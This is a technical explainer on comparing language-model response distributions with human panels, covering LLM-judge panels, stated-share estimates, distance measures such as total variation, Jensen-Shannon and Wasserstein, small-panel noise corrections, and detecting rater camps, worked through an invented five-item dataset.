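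Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used a larger panel and measured its value directly against the human distribution. Their error for an item is the sum, over the possible labels, of the squared difference between the panel's share and the human share. On the first of their three language inference datasets, one randomly chosen person's label has an expected error of about 0.454, and the pooled labels of m people have an expected error of 0.454 / m. The 32 models together had an error of 0.197, so they were worth 0.454 / 0.197 = 2.3 people. On the other two datasets they were worth 3.8 and 3.4 people. If further models resembled the existing ones, even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people on the three datasets.

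The same panels were equivalent to 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5 people on a measure of how varied the models' errors were. These figures are higher because the measure doesn't account for the size of the errors. It also squares the correlations between them, so it gives the same result for two models whose errors always cancel as for two whose errors always coincide. Averaging removes the error in the first case but doesn't reduce it in the second. A panel can therefore look diverse on this measure and still be far from the human distribution.

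Choosing a panel's members carefully helps somewhat. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members. In every case they found a replacement that made the panel more accurate, more varied and closer to the human distribution. The new models ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, but were less redundant than the strong models they replaced. Such a search needs human labels, so it can't replace collecting them.

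Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes how David Freeborn, a philosopher at its London campus, gave various models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a questionnaire on the main positions in philosophy. Most of the models often agreed with each other even where professional philosophers tend to disagree. For example, they generally favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat. Freeborn is cautious about calling such answers beliefs, since they may change with the prompt or under pressure in a conversation.

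Models that agree on a questionnaire may still behave differently. In Philosophy Bench, Benedict Brady tested leading models on 100 everyday ethical dilemmas. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude refused tasks rather than lie, while Grok did almost anything users asked. But such variety doesn't make a panel of models representative of people. If one model in five accepts a dishonest request, that is no reason to think 20% of people would.

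### Asking for an estimate

The last method is to ask the model how people would answer. A typical prompt gives the question and the answer scale, mentions a sample of, say, 882 Australians, and asks for the probability of each answer. This method needs only one call per item and works with models whose token probabilities aren't available.

Meister and colleagues compared this method with two others. They used 100 contested questions from US opinion polls, people's ratings of how likely they were to read each of 235 books, and 100 questions from international surveys. The models had to predict how particular groups answered. For the polls and books, the groups were Democrats, Republicans, men and women, and the polls also included Black people and White people. For the international surveys, the groups were people in particular countries. The models either stated the share of the group that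 gave each answer, wrote out 30 answers as if from members of the group, or supplied token probabilities. For the polls and books, the researchers also asked crowd workers to guess the shares.

On those two datasets, the average total variation from the real answers was 0.204 for GPT-4's stated shares, 0.237 for its lists of 30, and 0.250 for the people's guesses. The lists are at a disadvantage because even 30 perfect random draws would miss by about 0.115. Over all three datasets, GPT-4's token probabilities scored 0.550, much worse than the 0.363 for assuming that every option is equally popular.

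Companies have long since replaced all five models in this study, so the scores are out of date. The comparison with people is also an easy test, as Meister and colleagues acknowledge. People are poor at guessing what supporters of the other party think, and nobody would base a social survey on such guesses. A model meant to replace a survey should be compared with a second sample of actual respondents.

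Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, tested some newer models and another kind of estimate. Besides the shares, they asked the models for the mean and standard deviation of people's answers, and used these to build a bell curve that was cut off at the ends of the scale. They also averaged this curve with the stated shares. For comparison, they asked the models each question 500 times in the ordinary way.

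The first dataset had 144 short moral scenarios, which 727 Americans rated from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). The second had 38 questions about family and gender roles from an international survey of 32 countries. The table gives the total variation distance from the human answers, with all countries pooled and two questions without fixed answers left out.

| Method | GPT-5, moral scenarios | Four models' average, moral scenarios | GPT-4.1, family questions | Llama 3.3 70B, family questions |
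|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Personas | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.37 |
| Stated shares | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Stated mean and standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Average of the two estimates | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

GPT-5's moral ratings nevertheless had a correlation of 0.97 with the human averages.

The moral scenarios don't provide a clean comparison, because the repeated prompt was to rate the scenario itself, while the other prompts were to predict how people would rate it. The family questions are better evidence because the repeated prompt was to answer as one randomly selected participant. The gap there was still large.

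Weaker models had trouble stating the shares. Qwen-3-32B gave usable answers for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and those were inaccurate. Asking it for a mean and standard deviation worked better. But a bell curve built from them has only one peak, so it can't represent a split item. For item 3 of the invented dataset, the correct mean and standard deviation are 3 and 2. A bell curve with these values, cut off at 1 and 5 and rounded to whole numbers, puts about 80% of the answers on 2, 3 and 4, which none of the twenty raters chose. Dillion and colleagues tried a longer prompt that also asked about a second peak, but on average it did worse than the simple one, at 0.44.

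GPT-5 predicted only moderately well which scenarios would divide people, and its estimated standard deviations had a correlation of 0.53 with the real ones. The models' confidence in their answers did not reliably predict their errors. GPT-4.1's estimates of average answers were most accurate for the United States and least accurate for Japan, where the mean squared error was more than three times as large.

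Memorization could account for some of the success. The family survey came out after the developers had finished training both models, but it was the fifth round of a series, and the models may have learned from earlier results. Memorization is less of a concern for the moral scenarios, because half of them were newly written and the researchers found the same pattern on the new ones alone.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models describe people better than they imitate them, but that models trained on data about human behaviour tend to do the reverse. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when the researchers sampled its answers and last when they asked it to state the distribution. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that a few hours of extra training can narrow the gap between the two methods in ordinary models.

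### Estimators and respondents

A model can accurately state what share of people give each answer (a good *estimator*) even if its own answers don't match those shares (a bad *respondent*). In the test by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o's stated shares were closer to the survey results than its personas' answers were, with total variation distances of 0.22 and 0.46 on the same 100 questions.

A model's stated shares and its token probabilities can favor different answers. Liu and colleagues asked models to predict the opinions of people in particular countries. On average, for 37% of the questions, the option with the largest stated share was not the one with the highest token probability, which is the one the model gives at a temperature of zero. The stated shares were closer to the human distribution overall, mostly because they were more spread out. The two methods were about equally good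 at identifying the most popular answer.

A spread-out estimate can score well without reflecting much knowledge. Liu and colleagues asked OLMo-3.1-32B to estimate distributions of answers without naming a country. Of the 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-closest match to the model's estimates, although the model had been trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread nearly evenly over the options, so any fairly even estimate would have been close.

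Liu and colleagues propose mixing the model's stated shares with its token probabilities, giving the token probabilities just enough weight to preserve the model's most likely answer in most cases. Across six models, the mixture had the same top answer as the token probabilities on 95.6% of questions, up from 71.6% for the stated shares alone, but the total variation from human opinion also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture also isn't the distribution of answers that a user would get from the model.

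The midpoint model shows why the difference matters. It always answers 3 to item 3, but it might correctly estimate that half the raters would answer 1 and half would answer 5. A researcher who used only the stated estimate would conclude that the model matched the panel perfectly, and a company that then used the model to rate items would get only 3s.

The right method therefore depends on what the model will be used for. To find out whether an AI judge's ratings vary as people's do, researchers should sample its ratings repeatedly, using the same prompt and settings the judge will have in practice. To predict how the public will respond to a policy, they can ask the model to estimate the spread of responses, and it doesn't matter whether the model's own answers vary.

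Some uses, such as trying out a questionnaire before giving it to people, need simulated individuals. Meister and colleagues suggest having the model estimate the share of people who would give each answer, then using separate software to draw answers from those shares. If the shares are accurate, this produces an independent-draw model, because separate estimates for items 3 and 4 don't show how people's answers to them are linked. Personas allow such links because the same persona can answer every item.

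## Measuring the distance between two distributions

Several common measures give the distance between a model's response distribution and the panel's, and they can rank the same models differently. In the formulas below, pₖ is the share of the panel that gives answer k, and qₖ is the model's share of answer k.

### Total variation

*Total variation* adds up the differences in share over all the possible answers and halves the sum:

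TV = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Without the halving, each misplaced answer would count twice, once where it is missing and once where it appears. The result ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) gives an example from a US survey that asked how much people worried about paying their bills. Among the public, 34% worried a lot, 40% a little and 26% not at all. Among people earning at least $100,000, the figures were 12%, 43% and 45%. The total variation distance between the two groups is ½ (0.22 + 0.03 + 0.19) = 0.22, so 22% of the high earners would have to change their answers for the group to match the public.

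In the invented dataset, the midpoint model matches the panel on items 1 and 2 and shares no answers with it on items 3 and 4. On item 5, it leaves out the answers 2 and 4, which 40% of raters chose. Its average distance is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.48. The one-camp model leaves out half the panel's answers on items 3 and 4 and matches the panel on the other items, so its average distance is 0.20. The independent-draw model's average distance is 0.

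Total variation distance ignores the order of a rating scale. If every human rater answers 1, a model that always answers 2 and a model that always answers 5 both have a distance of 1 from the human ratings.

### Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergence

*Kullback-Leibler divergence* comes from information theory:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ / qₖ)

The divergence is how much more people's answers would surprise someone who expected the model's proportions than someone who expected the true ones, on average and in bits. Answers that no rater gave add nothing. But if even one rater gave an answer to which the model assigns zero probability, the divergence is infinite, as it is for both the midpoint model and the one-camp model on items 3 and 4.

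The order of the two distributions also matters. If the panel and the model are swapped, the one-camp model scores 1 bit on item 3, while the midpoint model's score is still infinite because nobody on the panel answered 3.

Researchers often avoid an infinite score by replacing each zero with a small probability, but the score then depends on the probability they choose. On item 3, the one-camp model's divergence from the panel is 2.3 bits if its chance of answering 5 is set to 1%, and 9.0 bits if it is set to one in a million.

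*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained AI judges to reduce this divergence and also used it to score them. The paper reads only the five most likely tokens and notes that the remaining probabilities are often below one in a million. Leaving out probabilities that small has a negligible effect on total variation. But if one rater in five gave an answer to which the judge assigned a probability of one in a million, that answer alone would add 3.5 bits to this divergence.

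*Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, m = (p + q) / 2:

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Any answer that occurs in either distribution also occurs in the average, so the result is always finite. It runs from 0 to 1 in bits, or to 0.69 with natural logarithms, and some papers report its square root instead. For the one-camp model on item 3, the average distribution is 75% 1s and 25% 5s. The panel's divergence from it is 0.21 and the model's is 0.42, and the score is their mean, 0.31. The midpoint model scores 1, the maximum. Like total variation, both divergences are unaffected by the order of the scale.

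Small Jensen-Shannon values are easy to misread, because they grow roughly with the square of the difference between the two distributions. If people split 50 to 50 and a model splits 60 to 40, the divergence is only 0.007 bits, and at 70 to 30 it is 0.03. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports values between 0.011 and 0.023 for models that estimated the distribution of answers to an American survey, and describes their estimates as essentially the human distribution. But on an evenly split yes-or-no question, 0.011 to 0.023 bits would mean the model's share of yes answers was off by about 12 to 18 percentage points.

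Measures differ in how heavily they weight errors on rare answers. The *chi-square* measure divides each squared difference by the human share, so predicting 6% for an answer that 1% of people gave adds 50 times as much to the distance as predicting 55% for an answer that 50% gave. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which simulated a survey of security experts, found that models looked closer to people under Jensen-Shannon than under chi-square. It attributes this to models that got the general shape of the distribution right but gave rare answers too often. The two measures have different scales, so the comparison is loose, but the explanation is consistent with the formulas.

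### Wasserstein distance

*Wasserstein distance*, also called earth mover's distance, takes the order into account. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes it as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. On a rating scale with evenly spaced points, it is

W = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|

where Pₖ and Qₖ are the shares of answers at or below point k. If everyone answers 1, a model that always answers 2 is at a distance of 1 and a model that always answers 5 is at a distance of 4.

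On item 3, half the panel's answers are at or below each of the points 1 to 4. None of the midpoint model's answers are at or below 1 or 2, and all of them are at or below 3 and 4. The difference is therefore 0.5 at each of the four points, and these add up to a distance of 2. The one-camp model is also at a distance of 2, because half of its answers would have to move four points.

Wasserstein distance is in the units of the scale, just as Moon and colleagues could give their distance in packs of noodles. This makes it easy to interpret but hard to compare between scales. It also assumes that the scale's steps are equal. Elangovan and colleagues point out that the step from "neutral" to "agree" may not be the same size as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Unordered labels such as "toxic" and "off-topic" have no natural distances between them. If every pair of labels is one unit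 apart, Wasserstein distance equals total variation.

A stricter version squares the distances that answers move, averages them and takes the square root. The midpoint model still scores 2 on item 3, since every answer moves two points, but the one-camp model scores √(0.5 × 4²) = 2.83. The square of this version splits into three parts:

W₂² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + difference in shape

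The shape part is 2σₘσₕ(1 − r), where σₘ and σₕ are the standard deviations of the model's and the panel's answers, and r is the correlation between the two sets of answers after sorting each from lowest to highest. On item 3, the squared distance is 0 + 4 + 0 = 4 for the midpoint model and 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 for the one-camp model. This formula penalises a model for varying more or less than people do, whereas the squared error in the second section penalised any variation.

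### Which error is worse?

| | Midpoint, item 3 | One-camp, item 3 | Midpoint, average | One-camp, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Kullback-Leibler, panel to model | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon, in bits | 1 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Wasserstein | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Wasserstein, squared version | 2 | 2.83 | 0.93 | 1.13 |

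The independent-draw model scores 0 on every measure.

The midpoint model scores clearly worse on total variation and Jensen-Shannon because, on split items, it gives an answer that nobody gave. The two models score the same on those items under Wasserstein distance, and the midpoint model scores better under the squared version because its answer is never more than two points from anybody's. The choice of measure therefore depends on whether it is worse to give an answer that nobody holds or to ignore half the panel. For political opinions, an invented middle position may be useless, so total variation is more suitable. If the ratings decide how much money people receive, the size of each error matters more, and Wasserstein distance is the better choice. Researchers should choose between the two measures before they see the scores, or report both.

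### Comparing the spread

A distance doesn't show what kind of error a model makes, so it helps to compare the spreads separately. The standard deviation works for rating scales, and entropy works for any set of answers:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and highest when every answer is equally common. It ignores how far apart the answers are, so items 1 and 3 both have an entropy of 1 bit, although their variances are 0.25 and 4. Item 5, which isn't a split item, has the highest entropy, at 1.37 bits, because its answers fall on three points instead of two. Variance is therefore better for finding split items on a rating scale.

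Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) show in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* that it can be useful to measure spread separately. They compared GPT-4o-mini with a survey of about 60,000 Americans on 84 policy questions, for 20 groups defined by race, gender and ideology. When the model answered 20 times as a member of a group, the standard deviation of its answers was on average 0.423 lower than people's. When it estimated the group's distribution directly, the standard deviation was 0.042 higher than people's.

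A difference in entropy can have a trivial cause. Rennard and Xypolopoulos also asked models to estimate how groups would answer. The estimates had 0.18 to 0.23 more entropy than the real answers, in natural-log units. About half of this excess disappeared when the researchers removed the option of refusing to answer. GPT-4o-mini had chosen that option 5.1% of the time, compared with 0.7% for people.

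Matching the mean and the spread still isn't enough. Ahn and colleagues compared skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, across the items of one dataset and found a correlation of only 0.40 between the model's predictions and the human answers. To test whether the predictions' narrow spread was to blame, they shifted and squeezed the human answers to match the predictions' means and spreads. The correlation was then 0.75, so much of the mismatch was in the shape itself.

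### How small panels distort the score

A panel is usually a sample of a larger population, and even a model that outputs the population's true distribution will not match a small sample exactly. Suppose people are truly split 50 to 50 and five of them rate an item. They split 3 to 2 in 20 of the 32 equally likely outcomes, 4 to 1 in 10, and 5 to 0 in two. The total variation distance from an even split is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 respectively, and it averages about 0.19 across the 32 outcomes.

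| Raters per item | Perfect model | Model that always gives the same one of the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

Small panels of raters make good models look worse but don't do this to very bad models, so the measured gap between good and very bad models narrows. In this case, the gap disappears when each item has only one rater.

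For n raters and any number of answers, Rennard and Xypolopoulos give an approximation for the perfect model's average score:

expected TV ≈ ½ √(2 / (πn)) · Σ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ))

In their simulations, the approximation was within 4% of the exact value for groups as small as 20. With five raters and an even split, it gives 0.18, which is still close. Wasserstein distance has the same problem, but the noise on item 3 is four times as large because the answers are four points apart, so a perfect model would score 0.35 on average against twenty raters.

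Researchers can also estimate the noise from the panel itself by randomly splitting the raters into two halves, measuring the distance between them, and averaging over many splits. On item 3 of the invented dataset, the average total variation between halves is 0.17. This is about twice what a perfect model would score against the full panel. Halving the raters increases the noise by a factor of √2, and comparing two noisy groups, instead of one with the truth, increases it by √2 again. Half of the split-half distance, here 0.09, is therefore the right *human floor* for a model whose distribution has no sampling noise of its own. The independent-draw model scores below the floor because it copies this panel's distribution. In a real study, a score far below the floor would suggest that the model had access to the panel's answers.

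Ignoring the floor can produce false findings. Rennard and Xypolopoulos had models estimate the answers of groups defined by one, two or three features, such as Black Republicans. For GPT-4o-mini, the total variation from the real answers rose from 0.212 with one feature to 0.269 with three. The split-half distance also rose, from 0.079 to 0.147, because fewer survey respondents have any given set of three features, so the larger error doesn't show that more specific groups are harder to predict. Republican atheists had a high error of 0.277, but sampling noise accounted for an expected 0.099 of it, and the remaining 0.178 was lower than the average for more typical groups.

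Such subtraction is only approximate. In the table above, the model that always gives the same answer has a true distance of 0.50, and subtracting the five-rater floor would reduce it to 0.31. The correction is exact for the squared difference in shares:

corrected squared distance = Σ (pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (n − 1)

Here, pₖ is the share of the panel that chose option k. The estimate for a single item can be negative, but the average over many items is right. Rennard and Xypolopoulos divide by n instead of n − 1. This hardly matters for their groups of 20 or more, but with five raters it would leave a fifth of the noise uncorrected. If q comes from repeated sampling, the model's sampling noise needs the same correction.

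Small panels also understate disagreement. With five raters, the variance as defined in the first section is on average a fifth too low. Multiplying it by n / (n − 1), where n is the number of raters, fixes this. For entropy, the *Miller-Madow correction* adds (K − 1) / (2n) in natural-log units, where K is the number of possible answers. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, the entropy of five raters' answers averages 0.83 bits instead of 1, and the correction raises the average to 0.98.

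The human comparison group should be the same size as the simulated group. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scored 53 held-out people as if they were simulated respondents, to estimate the best score a model could realistically achieve. They scored about 0.83 on the paper's combined measure of survey quality. The models had 100 simulated respondents, so the smaller human group was probably noisier, and the best achievable score is likely higher than 0.83.

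*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) used a split-half comparison to judge many ways of setting up a simulation. On a questionnaire about belief in a just world, the Wasserstein distance between halves of the human sample was 0.05. The distance between simulated and human responses averaged 0.19, and the middle 95% of simulations ranged from 0.04 to 0.36. A researcher who tried only one setup could have found a distance as small as that between two groups of people, or one seven times as large.

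### Scoring items with few raters

With a single rating per item, total variation can rank the less accurate model higher. If 70% of people would say yes, a model that gives the true shares has an average distance of 0.42 from one random person's answer, while a model that always says yes has an average distance of only 0.30.

A *proper scoring rule* avoids this, because a model gets its best average score by giving the true shares. One example is the *Brier score*, which compares the model's shares with one person's answer:

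Brier score = Σ (qₖ − aₖ)²

Here, aₖ is 1 for the answer the person gave and 0 for the others. In the same example, predicting the true shares scores 0.42 and always answering yes scores 0.60, so the better model now gets the better score, which is the lower one. On a rating scale, the *ranked probability score* applies the same calculation to the cumulative shares from the Wasserstein formula, so it penalizes near misses less. A third rule, the logarithmic score, is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the person's answer, and it is infinite if that probability was zero.

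These scores are meaningful only as averages over many ratings. When people disagree, even a perfect model can't average 0. The lowest possible average Brier score in this example is 0.42. Disagreement also sets a minimum for the average logarithmic score, known as cross-entropy. A perfect model would have a cross-entropy of 1 bit on item 3 and 0 on a unanimous item.

Elangovan and colleagues take a different approach and combine items. Their *binned Jensen-Shannon divergence* works as follows:

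1. Put items with the same median human rating into one bin. For unordered labels, use the most common human label instead.
2. Pool all the human ratings in each bin, and pool the model's ratings of the same items.
3. Calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two pools.
4. Average the results, weighting each bin by its share of the items.

If seven items each have three ratings with a median of 4, their bin has 21 human ratings, enough to form a rough distribution. The method needs no single correct label for each item. But errors on different items in a bin can cancel out. Items 3, 4 and 5 of the invented dataset all have a median of 3. The one-camp model gives only 1s on item 3 and only 5s on item 4, so its pooled answers match the panel's and its binned divergence is 0. The midpoint model has a binned divergence of 0.37.

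Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that binning can hide errors on individual items, and recommend also sorting items by agreement, as described in the fourth section. When Mistral Large 2 rated the coherence of summaries, its binned divergence was 0.30 on the most disputed items and 0.69 where all three experts agreed. Some of that gap is inevitable, because unanimous experts have no spread and any variation in the model's ratings counts as distance. But plotting the ratings bin by bin showed that the model never gave a 1 and almost never gave a 5, although more than 24% of the summaries had a median expert rating of 5.

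Using the same few raters to assign the bins and supply the ratings introduces another bias. Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions on which the population is evenly split. In the bin where most of the three said yes, 75% of their answers are yes, but a perfect model would still answer yes 50% of the time. It would score about 0.05 instead of 0, and adding items wouldn't fix this. Using some raters to assign the bins and others for the comparison removes this bias.

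### The 2025 shared task

In a *shared task*, research teams test their systems on the same data with the same measures. The Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) series consists of shared tasks for systems that predict how people will disagree. The second edition, described in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), used cross-entropy as its main measure. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) replaced cross-entropy for the third edition, citing research that found that it behaved counterintuitively.

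| Dataset | Possible answers | Measure for the distribution | Measure for individual raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | Yes or no | Manhattan distance | Error rate |
| Language inference | Three labels, more than one allowed | Manhattan distance, averaged over the labels | Error rate, averaged over the labels |
| Sarcasm | 1 to 6 | Wasserstein distance | Absolute distance divided by the length of the scale |
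| Paraphrases | −5 to 5 | Wasserstein distance | Absolute distance divided by the length of the scale |

*Manhattan distance* is the sum of the differences in share, which is twice the total variation. The best system for irony scored 0.422, so 21% of the answers were misplaced. Items in that dataset had about five ratings each. With so few ratings, even a perfect model of the population would score 0.35 on average on an item where people were split 70 to 30, so sampling noise could account for much of the system's error on disputed items.

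Leonardelli and colleagues note that Wasserstein scores aren't comparable between datasets, because the maximum score depends on the length of the scale. The lowest distance was 0.75 for sarcasm and 0.98 for paraphrases, which makes paraphrases look harder. Dividing each distance by the length of its scale gives 0.15 for sarcasm and 0.10 for paraphrases, which reverses the order.

The three best systems overall first predicted how each rater would answer and then combined the predictions into a distribution. They could do this because every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data. The same four people rated all the paraphrases. A system that learns those four people's habits can score below the floor for a random sample, but its score doesn't show how well it would predict other people's ratings.

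### Intervals over items and raters

An average distance also needs a margin of error. The *bootstrap* estimates one by randomly drawing as many items as the dataset contains, with replacement, and recalculating the average. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form a 95% confidence interval. Meister and colleagues used this method to obtain intervals of about ±0.006 around most of their average total variations. With only five items, the midpoint model's average of 0.48 has a standard error of about 0.20, which makes it too imprecise to rely on if the items are a sample of a larger set.

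Items that share respondents or a topic are not independent, and drawing them separately makes the interval too narrow. Rennard and Xypolopoulos drew whole survey waves instead, because the questions in each wave had the same respondents.

Drawing items shows how the result might change with other items of the same kind. To see how it might change with other people, researchers also draw raters, keeping each rater's answers together. But each new panel adds another layer of sampling noise, which pushes the distance up. The independent-draw model has a distance of 0 from the invented panel, but on item 3 its average distance from redrawn panels would be 0.09. The whole interval can therefore be too high. The corrected squared distance can avoid this if the correction accounts for both layers of noise. To determine which of two models is closer, researchers should score both on the same redrawn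 panels and report an interval for the difference.

### A reporting template

Gong and colleagues reported the difference in means, the difference in standard deviations and a Wasserstein distance for every comparison. With a human floor added, and the items grouped by how much people disagree, this becomes a compact summary. For the invented dataset it looks like this:

| | Items | Mean error | Spread error | Total variation | Wasserstein |
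|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint model | 1, 2 and 5 | 0 | −0.21 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Midpoint model | 3 and 4 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| One-camp model | 1, 2 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-camp model | 3 and 4 | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Independent-draw model | all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human floor | 1, 2 and 5 | – | – | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Human floor | 3 and 4 | – | – | 0.09 | 0.35 |

The mean error is the absolute difference between the model's mean and the panel's mean on each item, averaged over the items. The spread error is the model's standard deviation minus the panel's, so it is negative when the model varies too little and positive when it varies too much. The human floor is the average score a perfect model would get against twenty raters. For unordered labels, entropy can replace the standard deviation, and the mean and Wasserstein columns do not apply.

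A real report would add uncertainty intervals, the number of raters per item, and the method that produced the model's distribution. It should also use separate raters to group the items, for the same reason as with bins. The independent-draw model has zeros in every column because each column treats items separately and so can't measure how answers to different items are related.

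## Finding camps and placing the model among them

The independent-draw model matches the panel on every item but does not reproduce the link between items 3 and 4. Every rater who answered 1 to one of them answered 5 to the other, so the correlation between the two items is −1 across the raters, but it is 0 for the model.

Measuring one item at a time can't detect this, but comparing pairs of answers can. Half the raters gave the pair (1, 5) and half gave (5, 1). The model gives each of (1, 1), (1, 5), (5, 1) and (5, 5) a quarter of the time. Half of its pairs are ones that no rater gave, so the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs is 0.5. The mismatch grows with more items. If ten items divided the camps in the same way, only 2 of the model's 1,024 equally likely sets of answers would match any rater's.

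The model would still predict the result of each poll question well enough, but it would mislead a researcher who wanted to know how many supporters of one policy oppose another.

To compare pairs of answers, a researcher has to know which of the model's answers belong together. Answers from separate calls with the same prompt are generated independently, so there are no links between them to test. The researcher has to present all the items in one conversation or to the same persona.

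### Testing single items for a second peak

A search for camps usually starts with the split items. On a rating scale, *distance from unimodality* is a simple way to find them. Start at the most common answer and move outwards in both directions. On an item with a single peak, the shares never rise again. If they do rise, the distance is the largest rise from one point to the next. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) gives its maximum as 0.5, when two equal groups hold all the answers. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, use a version that runs from 0 to 1:

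normalised distance = largest rise / share of the most common answer

On item 3, the share falls from 0.5 to 0 after the first point and rises back to 0.5 at the last one, so the normalised distance is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. Items 1, 2 and 5 score 0, so the measure separates the two split items from the rest, whereas entropy was highest for item 5.

The *dip test* is an alternative for continuous answers, such as positions on a slider. It finds the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the answers and that of the closest single-peaked distribution, and compares this gap with what chance would produce. It works badly on short scales. Stretching the scale doesn't change the result, so a panel split between 1 and 2 gets the same score as one split between 1 and 5, and items 1 and 3 would get the same score as each other.

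Small panels produce false peaks. In the first section's example of five raters who answered 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5, the single 5 raises the normalised distance to 0.5. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos repeatedly sampled raters from four datasets and found that the estimates became steadier up to about 20 raters per item and improved little after that. Only two of the datasets had that many raters, and both come from the same project, so 20 is a rule of thumb.

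Even a clear second peak doesn't prove that there are camps. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also looked among each comment's raters for a subgroup of at least three whose answers had a single peak, to see whether some hidden grouping could explain the split. The search sometimes failed in the two datasets with about five raters per comment, but always succeeded in the two with about 70 or more. Success was almost guaranteed in the larger datasets, because with 70 raters and three possible answers, at least three people always give the same answer. Raters can always be divided into groups by their answers to one item, so a group counts as a camp only if it shows up on several items.

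### Grouping raters across items

*Clustering* groups raters whose answers are close on many items. The squared differences between two members of camp A add up to at most 6 over the five items (1 each on items 1 and 2, and 4 on item 5). Between members of different camps, items 3 and 4 alone contribute 16 + 16 = 32. Any standard clustering algorithm would recover the two camps from these distances.

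Unlike the invented raters, some real raters rate everything high and others rate everything low, so an algorithm may sort them into lenient and strict groups that have nothing to do with their views. Subtracting each rater's own average before calculating the distances removes most of this effect. The subtraction leaves the invented camps intact, because all twenty raters have the same average over items 3 and 4.

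*Latent class analysis* is a more formal method, and it copes better with missing ratings. It assumes that each rater belongs to one of several unseen camps, and that raters in the same camp answer each item independently. The probability of a particular set of answers is then

P(a₁, a₂, …) = Σ π_c · p_c1(a₁) · p_c2(a₂) · …

where the sum runs over the camps, π_c is the share of raters in camp c, and p_c1(a₁) is the share of that camp that gives answer a₁ to item 1. A program looks for the shares that make the observed answers most probable, and calculates how likely each rater is to belong to each camp.

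With only one camp, this formula is the independent-draw model. That model gives each rater's answers to items 3 and 4 a probability of 1/4, while the two-camp version gives them 1/2. Adding camps never worsens the fit to the existing answers, so the researcher should choose the number of camps by how well each version predicts held-back answers.

Clustering algorithms return groups even when there are none to find, and the number of groups can depend on the method, as it did for the physicists in the second section. Shuffled data provide a check:

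1. Shuffle the answers to each item among the raters, separately for each item. This keeps every item's distribution but breaks the links between items.
2. Run the same clustering on the shuffled data, and record how tight the groups are.
3. Repeat this about a thousand times, and accept the original camps only if they are clearly tighter than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

The independent-draw model would produce a panel like the shuffled one, so the check shows whether the raters differ from that model. In the invented dataset, only one in 184,756 possible shuffles would give a correlation of −1 between items 3 and 4. Shuffling also removes consistent differences in strictness between raters, which is another reason to subtract each rater's average first.

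If there are enough items, researchers can use half of the items to find the camps and then test whether membership predicts answers to the other half. They shouldn't pool answers to different items to make up for a small panel, because Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos show that opposite splits can hide each other. If they pooled items 3 and 4, each camp would have ten 1s and ten 5s, and would look divided although its members agree completely on each item.

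### Scoring the model against each camp

Once the camps are known, each can serve as its own panel. The table gives the average total variation distance over the five items, and the distance for pairs of answers to items 3 and 4. It also includes a *two-camp model*, which picks a camp at random at the start of each conversation and answers as that camp throughout.

| | Whole panel | Camp A | Camp B | Worst camp | Pairs, items 3 and 4 |
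|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint model | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1 |
| One-camp model | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Independent-draw model | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Two-camp model | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The one-camp model matches one half of the panel perfectly and is 0.40 away from the other half. This shows up in the distance to the worst camp but not in the average distance, which is 0.20. No model can get its worst-camp distance below 0.20 here, because the camps are 0.40 apart and a single distribution can't be closer than 0.20 to both. The independent-draw model and the two-camp model differ only in the last column, so a full comparison needs both the worst-camp distance and the links between items.

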